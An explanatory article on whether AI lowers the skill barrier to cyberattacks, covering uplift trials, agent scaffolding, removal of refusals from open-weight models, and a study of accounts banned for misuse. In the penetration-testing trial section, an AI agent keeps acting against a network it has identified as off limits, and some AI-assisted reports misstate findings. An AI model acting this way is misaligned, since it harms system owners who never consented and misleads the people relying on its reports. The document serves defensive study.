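# How AI lowers the skill barrier to cyberattacks and how defenders anticipate such risks

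## What skill a cyberattack takes and how tools have replaced it

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer, network or online service without permission, or to stop it from working, usually to steal, change or destroy information. Criminals attack for money, states for intelligence or military advantage, activists for a political cause, and some people for the challenge. Most of the work has traditionally needed trained people. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write and analyze program code, which raises the question of whether people with little training can now do what once took an expert. Researchers, governments and AI companies have studied this question through trials, records of misuse and analysis of actual attacks. Some of them also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

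Skill matters more for cyberattacks than for some other weapons. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a 2025 paper on organizations whose defenses lag behind, compares them with biological weapons, which require access to a laboratory, and radiological weapons, which require radioactive material. Governments can control both, but a cyberattack requires no such goods. According to the paper, the bottleneck has been a shortage of skilled operators. The skill barrier is the knowledge and practice a person needs to carry out an attack.

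### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Almost all software contains mistakes. Most are only a nuisance, but some let people do things they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records or run programs on somebody else's machine. A flaw of this kind, whether in the software or in how its owner has configured it, is called a vulnerability. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the word more broadly to include useful features that attackers misuse and user errors, such as an easily guessed password. The narrower meaning is more useful here because fooling a person and breaking a program take different skills.

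An exploit is a program or procedure that makes use of a vulnerability, and creating one that works takes more than knowing that the flaw exists. A patch is the software maker's repair, and it protects only customers who install it. In the year before the NCSC's paper appeared, the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue, added nearly 8,000 verified software vulnerabilities. Customers use such announcements to learn what to repair, but attackers can also learn from them where to look, so the days just after an announcement are among the most dangerous.

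A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch because the maker does not yet know of it. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *zero day attack* in its glossary as one that exploits "a previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability". In 2016, some zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds. Most attackers do without them. The NCSC observed that common, off-the-shelf malware relies on known flaws, most of which already have patches. Exploiting a known flaw also takes less precision than exploiting an unknown one, according to *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, a news article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM.

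### A break-in from start to finish

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. The best-known scheme is the "kill chain" from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The NCSC has a simpler one with four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect.

In an invented example, an attacker wants to hold a veterinary medicine wholesaler's customer records for ransom. The company has two hundred employees and a website where clinics place their orders. The attacker surveys the company mostly by reading. Job advertisements list the software the company uses, employees' public profiles show who looks after it, and the website turns out to run on an old version of a common program. The program's maker published a patch four months ago, but the wholesaler has not installed it.

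Delivery means reaching a point where the attacker can use the flaw. This is easy here because the website can be reached from the internet. With a better-protected target, the attacker might have had to email an employee and hope for a careless click. Next comes the breach, in which an exploit for the old flaw gives the attacker control of the web server.

The records are on another machine, so the attacker has to work out what other machines the company owns, which of them matters, and how to reach it from a server that was never meant to connect to it. After several failed attempts, the attacker gains control of an administrator's account and, through it, the customer database. The attacker then copies the data over a week, slowly enough not to stand out from ordinary traffic, before sending a ransom demand.

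The wholesaler had several chances to prevent this. Installing the patch would have blocked the intrusion, tighter limits on the administrator's account would have protected the database, and someone monitoring the network might have noticed the copying. The NCSC describes three real intrusions into British organizations in which network monitoring exposed the attackers before they reached their final goal. In one case they had already infected more than 300 computers, and the clean-up was expensive.

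### The kinds of skill

The wholesaler's attacker used a flaw that someone else had found and the software's maker had announced. Finding a new flaw can take months and produce nothing. It involves reading a lot of code, or feeding a program many odd inputs, and then recognizing which of the resulting faults affect security.

Writing an exploit is an unusual kind of programming. The programmer has to make someone else's software misbehave in one precise way, on a machine they cannot inspect. People who are good at finding flaws are often good at writing exploits too, but many competent programmers can do neither.

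Working inside an unfamiliar network takes judgment more than programming. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of a beginner learning to test systems for weaknesses, reports that newcomers to practice exercises struggle to handle many tools, make sense of unfamiliar output, and coordinate several steps of an attack. People usually learn these skills through experience. Some targets also require knowledge of another field. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, notes that some techniques from office computing may carry over to industrial equipment. Using them effectively still depends on understanding the equipment's communication protocols, the physical process it controls, and the engineering of the particular site.

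Deceiving people takes no programming. The attacker has to choose a target, learn enough about them to be plausible, and write or talk convincingly in the right language.

An attacker must avoid detection throughout the operation. Beginners tend to produce bursts of activity that monitoring systems flag. Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Communications of the ACM that a skilled intruder "surgically moves within a system" and avoids whatever would reveal the intrusion.

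### What an attacker could buy or download before AI

Unskilled attackers have been running programs written by other people for almost as long as the internet has existed. The insulting name for them, script kiddies, dates from the late 1980s. A Carnegie Mellon report for the US Department of Defense described them in 2000 as people who use well-known techniques and ready-made programs to search for weak computers, often at random and with little grasp of the possible consequences. Toolkits for making viruses were circulating by then, and someone used one to make the Anna Kournikova virus of 2001.

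In 2006 the security company Sophos found a malware kit called Webattacker, apparently made by a group of Russian programmers, on sale for about fifteen dollars with technical support included. The kit bundled at least seven exploits for common software, including web browsers, with tools to set up a malicious website and send spam to lure people there. If a visitor's computer was unpatched, the site infected it with a program that could steal passwords. Buyers needed very little technical knowledge, and the sellers seem to have updated the kit as new flaws were discovered.

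The NCSC calls tools of this kind "commodity" capabilities and contrasts them with "bespoke" ones, which specialists develop for a particular purpose. Bespoke tools usually become commodities once someone discovers them in use, sometimes within days. Thousands of people can then reuse work that an expert had to do only once. Capable attackers use commodity tools too, because they are cheaper and generally good enough.

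Attackers could buy much of the skill they needed long before language models existed. Public catalogues listed known flaws for free, exploits came in kits, and someone with enough money could buy a zero-day. Attackers who had broken into a network sometimes sold the access to others, so the buyer could skip the first stages of an attack.

Judgment was harder to build into a tool. A kit works only on systems that its exploits fit, and a buyer who meets something unexpected has to understand it or give up. Script kiddies are also bad at concealment. They leave traces that lead investigators to them, or attack companies whose defenses already recognize the tool. Some have crashed their own computers while developing malware, and the automatic error report sent their source code to Microsoft.

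Attackers with little skill can still do harm. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Communications of the ACM that Lapsus$ and Killnet were successful groups whose members were young or knew comparatively little. They deceived people and flooded websites with traffic. Morin named FIN7 as an example of a highly skilled criminal group. The skill barrier has always been low for crude attacks and high for patient, targeted ones, so any claim that AI has lowered it needs to specify the type of attack.

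### The prediction of 2018

The idea that AI would lower the skill barrier to cyberattacks predates today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) predicted that for many familiar attacks, progress in AI would "expand the set of actors who are capable of carrying out the attack". The report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, and its 26 authors came from universities, research institutes, companies and civil-society groups. It covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years.

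The argument starts from three properties of AI systems. A trained system is often efficient, meaning that it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. It is often scalable, since its owner can run more copies. It also spreads easily, because software and research findings are much easier to obtain than hardware. Cheap tools that spread easily let more people carry out attacks. Scalable tools let existing attackers strike more often and target victims who were once not worth the effort.

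The main example is spear phishing, in which the attacker writes to one person while posing as a friend or colleague. Doing this well takes skilled labor, because the attacker has to pick a valuable target, research that person's contacts and write a message that fits. Brundage and colleagues reasoned that if software did some of the research and writing, more people could carry out these attacks, and an attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language. They added that people who feel anonymous and distant from their victims may be more willing to attack.

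*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, acknowledged that there was little evidence for its forecast and no known, publicly documented attack that had used AI. It relied on demonstrations by researchers, such as an automated system from the company ZeroFox that wrote tweets to match a user's interests and got many people to click on a link in them. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, programs attacked one another while defending themselves, but the winner did poorly against human experts. The forecast also assumed that adequate defenses would not develop in the meantime.

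Most of the 2018 report's digital examples are systems that each do one job, such as choosing victims or discovering flaws. They barely mention a general assistant that a beginner can question in plain language. The report's reasoning also applies to such an assistant, but an attacker can learn from one too, a possibility the report did not stress.

### Agents, scaffolding and open-weight models

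A language model by itself only produces text. It can describe a step in an attack, but somebody has to carry the step out. Scaffolding is the code, instructions and tools around a model that close this gap. The model proposes an action, the scaffolding performs it and passes back the result, and the model chooses what to do next. A model that works in this way over many steps is an agent. (Some agents also rewrite their own scaffolding, which makes them hard to check.)

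Scaffolding can matter as much as the model inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, mentions cases in which outsiders reportedly used scaffolding to draw stronger hacking abilities from a model than pre-release tests had found. An agentic attack framework is ready-made scaffolding that takes a model through several attack stages with little human direction. It is the nearest thing to a successor to the malware kit, but the model can respond to what it finds.

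How easily attackers can misuse a model also depends on who controls it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse certain requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set during training, and run the model themselves. Attackers can then work offline without oversight and retrain the model to remove the refusals, and its maker cannot take it back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones in 2025, so a safeguard on a closed model may do little more than delay attackers.

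### Uplift, and four ways to lower the barrier

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than a similar person can do without it. If 10 out of 100 beginners complete a task without AI and 25 out of 100 similar beginners complete it with AI, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift can also be measured as time saved. The people without AI should have everything else a real beginner could get, including search engines and existing tools. Otherwise, the measured uplift will include help that was already available without AI. Uplift also differs between groups, and an expert who would have succeeded anyway may save only some hours.

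AI could lower the barrier in four ways, and they leave the person with very different amounts to do.

When a model is used for teaching, it explains ideas, interprets confusing error messages and suggests what to study next. The person still does the work and keeps the skill afterwards. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) use "onboarding" for help that gets a beginner started, whether by teaching basic skills or simply by motivating them to continue, and "execution" for help that improves performance across all the tasks.

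An AI model writes the program that the attacker could not. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that script kiddies used to depend on more skilled programmers for this, even when the flaw was public. The attacker still has to know what to ask for and what to do with the result, but underground markets have begun to sell packaged AI tools to people who know neither.

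During an attack, the person reports what has happened and the model recommends what to do next. In the invented break-in, the attacker needed this help, which no kit could have supplied, after finding that the web server did not hold the records.

When an agent carries out the whole attack, the person only names a target and perhaps approves a step now and then. The remaining skill barrier is obtaining the agent, setting it up, paying for it and getting past any refusals. Comparing people with and without AI reveals less here because the person contributes so little. Researchers can test the agent alone instead, but the test has to resemble a real target. According to *SoK*, how much of the work AI can take over depends on the target's complexity, the tools available, the operator's skill and how realistic the setting is.

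## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Researchers measure uplift by giving people similar hacking exercises with and without AI and comparing how far they get. Most exercises resemble capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into a deliberately weak system and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. These exercises are harmless and easy to score, but it is harder to ensure that access to AI is the only difference between the two conditions.

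An early study at Meta had this problem. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the rest had technical backgrounds outside security. Everyone spent an hour on one exercise without a language model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, the non-experts completed 22 percent more phases of the attack and spent about nine minutes less on each phase, while the experts completed 6 percent fewer phases. Results varied so much from person to person that neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. None of the non-experts finished either exercise.

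Even a significant gain would have been hard to interpret. Everyone used the model second, after an hour of practice, and some participants may have been hurrying because the session had run into their next meeting.

Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't is even riskier. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports on a 2026 competition run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 17 of the top 25 finishers used AI agents. Many of them were already strong players, so simply comparing them with the other teams would overstate how much the AI helped.

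A randomised trial avoids both problems by assigning people at random to work with or without AI. On average, the two groups then start with the same talent, practice and patience.

### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, an American nonprofit research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people exercises in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of them could use AI, and the other half worked without it as a control group. The researchers also sorted people by skill to compare novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in security.

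The AI tools were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading chatbots of 2025. The exercises formed three attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack. Participants had eight hours to work on the exercises.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The uplift for complete attacks was generally not statistically significant.

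The harder chains provide little evidence about complete attacks, because a group that gets halfway has the same completion rate as one that gets nowhere. Results for individual tasks are more informative. Novices gained most on the first tasks of a chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as onboarding, the help that gets beginners started and keeps them going. One recommendation based on this finding is that security teams prepare for attackers who persist longer than they used to.

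Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. They also cover only people who finished, and random assignment does not make the finishers in the two groups comparable. For example, if AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, their times would count in the AI group, while similar people in the control group would have failed and been left out. The measured gain in speed would then be too small.

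Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. Of those, 40 percent needed three or more follow-ups, so refusals seriously slowed about a fifth of the AI group.

### Why an 18-point difference can be insignificant

A hypothetical example shows how a difference of this size can fail a significance test. Suppose that 78 of the participants were novices, 39 in each group, and that 12 completed the easiest chain without AI and 19 with it. The completion rates would be 31 and 49 percent, a difference of 18 points that amounts to just seven people.

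Random assignment makes groups equal only on average. In any one trial, a few more gifted novices may end up on one side. The standard error estimates how much the difference would vary if researchers repeated the trial with new people:

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 39 + 0.49 × 0.51 / 39) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, here from roughly −3 to +39 points, which includes zero. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap of 18 points or more, in either direction, in about one trial in ten. By convention, researchers call a result significant only if chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one trial in twenty.

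The AI may still have had an effect, since the interval also includes a gain of 35 points, which would more than double the number of novices who succeed. The best single estimate is still a gain of 18 points, but the data fit anything from slight harm to a very large benefit. The trial would need about 113 novices in each group, nearly three times as many as it had, for a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points.

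Whether a difference is statistically significant also depends on the success rate without AI. If 2 of 39 novices had succeeded without AI and 9 of 39 with it, the same 18-point difference would have been significant, because rates close to zero vary less from one sample to the next.

Evidence that novices gain more than technical people is weaker still. Novices gained 18 points and technical people gained 5, a difference of 13, but each figure has its own margin of error. If the technical groups were about as large and as successful as the hypothetical novice groups, the interval around the 13-point difference would run from about −17 to +43. Aguirre and colleagues describe their evidence on this point as limited.

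### Whether beginners gain most

Researchers can learn more from a small group by counting completed steps instead of completed attacks. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices eight tasks that a script kiddie might attempt. In 101 attempts, people who had code from mid-2025 models got an average of 0.88 steps further than people who had only the internet (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

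A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, also favored people with the code, but the difference was not significant. It estimated a 59 percent chance (interval 46 to 72 percent) that a random person with the code would outperform a random person without it, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

Weaker participants gained more from AI. Among people who completed tasks both with and without it, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 percent of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly on one attempt tend to do better on another, with or without help.

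Results from a large competition suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day Hack The Box event in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams were much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The teams were not randomly assigned, so AI may not have caused the difference.

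Beginners might benefit less, though, plausibly because they write worse requests. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges and analyzed 2,299 chat messages between them and an AI assistant. Experts wrote requests full of technical detail, while novices tended to write poor ones, and some repeated a question in the hope of a better answer. But a few beginners used the assistant as a teacher and solved challenges they could not otherwise have approached.

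Experience with AI also mattered. People who knew little about security but had often used AI for such problems achieved competitive scores, while others with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. A trial that classifies people only by their security skills can therefore group novices who are experienced with AI together with novices who are not.

Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human players. The best agent scored high enough for second place in the contest and cost $96 in model fees.

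### Penetration testers in matched pairs

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In a November 2026 study, *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and paired them, mainly by how much experience they had. They then randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Pairing reduces the risk that one group happens to get most of the skilled testers.

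Each participant had eight hours and a separate copy of the same simulated company network. Only its outer zone was accessible from outside, and three internal zones lay behind a firewall. Participants knew one entry address and which systems they had permission to test. The AI group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yu and colleagues chose this combination partly because it rarely refused requests during authorized testing.

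Participants reported whatever weaknesses they could demonstrate rather than capturing a flag, and experts scored each valid finding from 1 to 8 points for severity. The researchers also ran the same AI alone on the network once, with the same time limit. Together, the participants and the AI produced 128 distinct findings.

| | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
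| Highest score | 135 | 158 | one run only |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Had findings on internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | no |
| Actions against forbidden targets, in total | 505 | 8 | 73 |

The tester with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 trials. Forty people were enough to detect the effect because it was large and the score gave credit for partial progress.

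The trial included no complete beginners. Each group had three people with extensive experience of real tests, ten who had worked independently over a sustained period, six with established hands-on experience, and one who had only worked on practical projects. Yu and colleagues compared the two groups as a whole, so the trial cannot show how much participants at each level of experience gained from using AI.

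AI seems to have helped ordinary testers a great deal, but it did not raise the top score. The median tester had 14 findings with AI and 2 without, while the highest score went to someone working without AI. The group without AI also made 16 findings that nobody in the AI group made, 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

The AI group submitted 411 findings and the other group 139, so the experts had more to check from the AI group. They rejected about a quarter of the AI group's findings and about a fifth of the other group's. One AI-assisted report attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine. Another described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, although no takeover had occurred.

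With AI, 15 of the 20 testers went beyond the systems they had permission to test, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. Four people accounted for most of the 505 forbidden actions. In one case the AI suggested testing a forbidden network, and the tester selected that option. The AI treated the choice as permission and continued even after identifying the network as off limits. This is not a form of uplift, because criminals already act without permission, but AI-assisted testers could enter systems that the company hiring them never agreed to have tested.

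### Where the AI alone stopped

The AI working alone scored above the average of both groups but never got past the outer network. It kept investigating one application and made valid findings there, but none of them led further into the network. When one tester's AI got stuck on the same application, the tester sent it back to a different one, through which it reached the internal network.

Two other testers got similar reports from their AI that it had run out of promising options. One accepted this and stopped. The other asked for a broader search, and the AI found a way in. The testers intervened 1,131 times in all, almost half the time to tell the AI what to do next. The AI did most of the technical work rather than just advising a human attacker, and the testers decided where it should look.

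A beginner could have supplied some of that direction, since asking an AI to keep looking takes no training. However, another tester knew from experience that an attempt was taking too long and asked the AI to investigate, and it found and corrected the problem. The trial cannot separate the effects of persistence and expertise because everyone in it had some of both. A single run also does not show what the AI would usually do alone. On another attempt, it might have moved to the more useful application without help.

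### Exercises and real targets

Capture-the-flag players know that a solution exists. Yu and colleagues came closer to real work by letting participants decide what was worth pursuing, but their network was still a simulation that nobody was actively defending. Beginners tend to make noise that could alert defenders, so a trial without defenders can overstate what beginners would achieve against a real company.

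Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests are expensive to build, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. Exercises that measure only attackers also miss any benefit defenders may get from AI.

Other features of these trials make attacks harder than they are in practice. Participants have to attack an assigned system, while a criminal can look for an easier one. They also have only eight hours, which is short for someone learning as they go, and they can't return the following week if they fail, as a real attacker could. For a beginner, the uplift from AI could be larger or smaller over a month than over a day. AI might help a beginner persist, but someone without AI would also have time to learn from books and videos.

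Refusals further complicate the measurement. The RAND trial measured what people could do with chatbots that sometimes declined to help. Yu and colleagues largely removed refusals, so their trial comes closer to measuring what AI can do for a user when it doesn't refuse. A determined attacker can try to avoid refusals by switching to an open-weight model. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

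Records of real-world misuse avoid the artificial setting of a trial, but they have no control group to show what the attacker would have achieved without AI.

### Models that were soon out of date

A careful trial takes months to run and analyze, and the models improve in the meantime. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 internal estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models exceeded that trend. The newest chatbots in the RAND trial dated from August 2025, and the results appeared at the end of May 2026. At AISI's estimated rate, the length of tasks the best models could complete would have doubled twice in that time, to about four times as long.

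Sperisen and colleagues at RAND tested the effect of this delay by giving their own challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in less than an hour, including challenges that almost nobody had completed the year before, even with a chatbot and eight hours to work. Model fees for the full set totaled less than $20. The researchers used straightforward requests that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they mainly helped by dealing with processes that had stopped responding.

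This test of AI agents had no novices and no control group, so it does not yield a new uplift figure. But it changes how to interpret the earlier result. In 2025 a beginner had to understand and carry out a chatbot's advice, but Sperisen and colleagues argue that for the same exercises in 2026, a beginner mainly has to be able to install the agent.

One model used progress that another model had already made on a target system, which saved it time and money. To get a fair measure, testers need to restore the system after every attempt. Attackers could benefit in the same way if a company has not fully cleaned up after an earlier intrusion.

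Results from biology trials also become outdated as models improve. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 trial in which language models had given novices little help with laboratory work. The models had often given wrong advice, and newer models did better. Without the transcripts, readers could easily have blamed the result entirely on the novices' lack of hands-on skill. When a cyber trial finds little uplift, it may likewise be because the model gave wrong answers or because the person couldn't use correct ones.

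The point where Yu and colleagues' AI stopped is not a general limit either. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult practice network AISI had built. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the models worked autonomously, and that the simulated company network had been hardened against attack and contained no planted way in.

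## Records of misuse: banned accounts and reported incidents

AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do, which trials with volunteers can't show. They search their services for misuse, close the accounts they catch and sometimes publish what they learned. Many of these reports are case studies of unusual attacks. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found and warns that they aren't typical.

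A larger study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026), analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

### How the accounts entered the study

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its investigators. It banned other accounts that year, but Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to reconstruct the user's methods. They treat each account as one attacker, although a person can open several accounts and several people can share one.

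To compare the users, the researchers used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods from MITRE, an American nonprofit. The catalogue divides attackers' aims into 14 "tactics", such as getting in, avoiding detection and moving from one machine to another. Under each tactic it lists techniques, the specific ways attackers have pursued that aim. In the invented attack on the veterinary wholesaler, the step from the web server to the customer database would count as "lateral movement".

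The researchers summarized each user's activity, identified the techniques in the summary and matched them to catalogue entries. They counted 13,873 actions, an average of nearly 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Not every one of these actions was a step in a real attack. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual survey of break-ins, includes an analysis of 793 of the accounts. The analysis counts a technique if the user had the model write code for it or if an agent carried it out. The data therefore don't distinguish someone who asked for a program and never ran it from someone who broke into a company.

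Every observed action matched an entry in the catalogue, but the catalogue has no entry for an agent that links several stages of an attack and chooses the next step itself. Counting techniques therefore misses some of what makes an attacker dangerous. A state-sponsored espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 although it used only 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts.

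### Why the risk score adds its parts

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 based on threat, vulnerability and impact. "Threat" (up to 35 points) covers how clearly the user intends harm, how skilled they are, what other intelligence suggests about them, and how they try to avoid detection. "Vulnerability" (up to 35 points) measures how far the model could help with the requested harm, with extra weight for coding agents and other forms of access that let a user automate actions. "Impact" (up to 30 points) measures actual or potential consequences. The total places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

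Security specialists usually calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. This makes sense for estimating whether an attack will succeed, because even a determined attacker with no way in does no damage, so the risk should be zero. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which users deserve attention, even if one of the three parts is missing or unclear.

In their first example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working attack tool. The user has no harmful intent, so multiplication gives zero, even though the tool could do damage. In their second, someone with obvious criminal intent builds working malware, but investigators have found no victim. Multiplication again gives zero, at the point when a warning would be most useful.

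These numbers are invented. The last column is the product of the three parts, scaled so that full marks on all three would give 100.

| Invented account | Threat (of 35) | Vulnerability (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Sum | Scaled product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who made an attack tool by accident | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Criminal with malware but no known victim | 30 | 28 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
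| User with moderate marks on everything | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6.4 |

The moderate user has 40 percent of the available points in each part, so the product is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. This user ranks first when the parts are multiplied but last when they are added. An investigator with time for only one account would probably do better to use the sum and investigate the criminal. Real accounts would seldom score exactly zero for impact, because potential consequences also count.

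A drawback of adding the marks is that a high mark in one part can make up for a low mark in another. The beginner in the table, for example, gets 50 points without wanting to hurt anyone. Guru and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction, so an attack with a score of 60 isn't necessarily twice as likely to succeed as one with a score of 30.

The score also does not measure uplift. The user's own skill adds points, so an expert who needed little help can score higher than a beginner who would have failed alone.

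### What the users wanted help with

Most users wanted help preparing an attack. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67 percent) used Claude to develop malware. About 65 percent worked on disguising malicious code, and 55 percent on getting around or disabling security software.

Far fewer used AI once they were inside a network. It helped 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, with lateral movement. That tactic, together with gaining higher privileges, stealing data and causing damage, made up less than a tenth of all observed actions. Malware kits could already supply much of what the majority asked for, but they could not give this minority the advice it wanted during an attack.

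The 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. No other technique was as good a marker of high risk. Some of this difference may come from how the score works, since a user already inside a victim's network is likely to get more points for impact.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues report that the growth was concentrated among users who wanted help with the most harmful activities, including stealing passwords and lateral movement (moving through a network). Lateral movement alone can't explain the rise. If each half had 416 accounts, the rise would amount to about 94 more accounts at medium risk or higher, but only 54 accounts engaged in lateral movement in the whole year.

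The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. The mix shifted slightly toward later stages of an attack. Searching a network for valid user accounts became 8.9 percent more frequent, while phishing fell by 8.6 percent and the development of malware and other tools by 12 percent.

A modest change in scores can move many accounts over a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would be enough to raise the share of accounts above the threshold from 33 to 56 percent. The accounts also seem to have moved mostly from the low tier to the medium tier. In the data Verizon received, which ended in February 2026, less than 1 percent of accounts were in the high or critical tiers.

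### Whether the rise means a lower barrier

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, argues that activities inside a compromised network used to require technical knowledge, and that AI can now perform them for less sophisticated attackers. Help Net Security's news report made a stronger claim in its headline, *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. "Pull off" suggests success, but the study mostly records what people asked a model to do and doesn't give a success rate for less skilled attackers.

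Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the recorded rise in risk. Suppose, for example, that 400 low-risk and 200 medium-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches one in ten of each group and bans 40 low-risk and 20 medium-risk accounts, so a third of the banned accounts are medium-risk. In the second half, it still catches one in ten low-risk attackers but now catches one in four medium-risk attackers, so it bans 40 low-risk and 50 medium-risk accounts. The medium-risk share rises to 56 percent even though the number of attackers in each group has not changed.

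Better detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching medium-risk users and no better at catching low-risk ones. That seems like a large change for six months. A smaller improvement could still explain part of the rise, and Anthropic was looking for more serious misuse during this time.

Requiring enough detail may have had a similar effect. A person who asks two suspicious questions and leaves gives investigators little to summarize, while an agent working inside a network produces a long record. The study probably underrepresents people who tried something once and gave up, many of whom would have been beginners.

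All 832 accounts belonged to Anthropic customers, so the sample excludes people who used other companies' models or ran an open-weight model on their own computers. It also excludes Claude users whose misuse Anthropic didn't detect. Experienced attackers have more reason to avoid a service that monitors for misuse, and they are better at hiding. The sample may therefore overstate the importance of low-skilled users in cybercrime as a whole.

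Anthropic designed the score, applied it to its own users and used its own model for part of the grading. Some of its choices affect the comparison between the two halves. About 80 percent of the users had misused the coding agent Claude Code, and using it adds more points to the score than using a chat window. If people switched from chat to the agent during the year, the average score could rise even if nobody attempted anything worse. However, the researchers found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk between users of different interfaces.

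The scores also include skill, so they would have risen if more experts had started using Claude in the second half, even if the skill barrier had not fallen. Guru and colleagues saw more specialized attackers in that period, along with more low- and mid-skilled users who wanted help with live operations. Only the increase in low- and mid-skilled users is evidence of a lower barrier, but the 56 percent figure combines both groups.

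### The weak link between skill and risk

For the study's strongest evidence for the inference, Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score and compared skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8 percent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score, which suggests that low-skilled users could be nearly as worrying as skilled ones.

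A weak correlation is what one would expect if AI now does the difficult work, but it can also result from poor measurement. Claude graded each user's skill from their requests and tool use. A beginner who pastes in an expert's text may look like an expert, and an expert who writes short, casual requests may look like a beginner. Suppose half the variation in these grades is random error and the rest of the score has none. A true correlation of 0.40 would then appear as 0.28, because the error multiplies it by the square root of one half.

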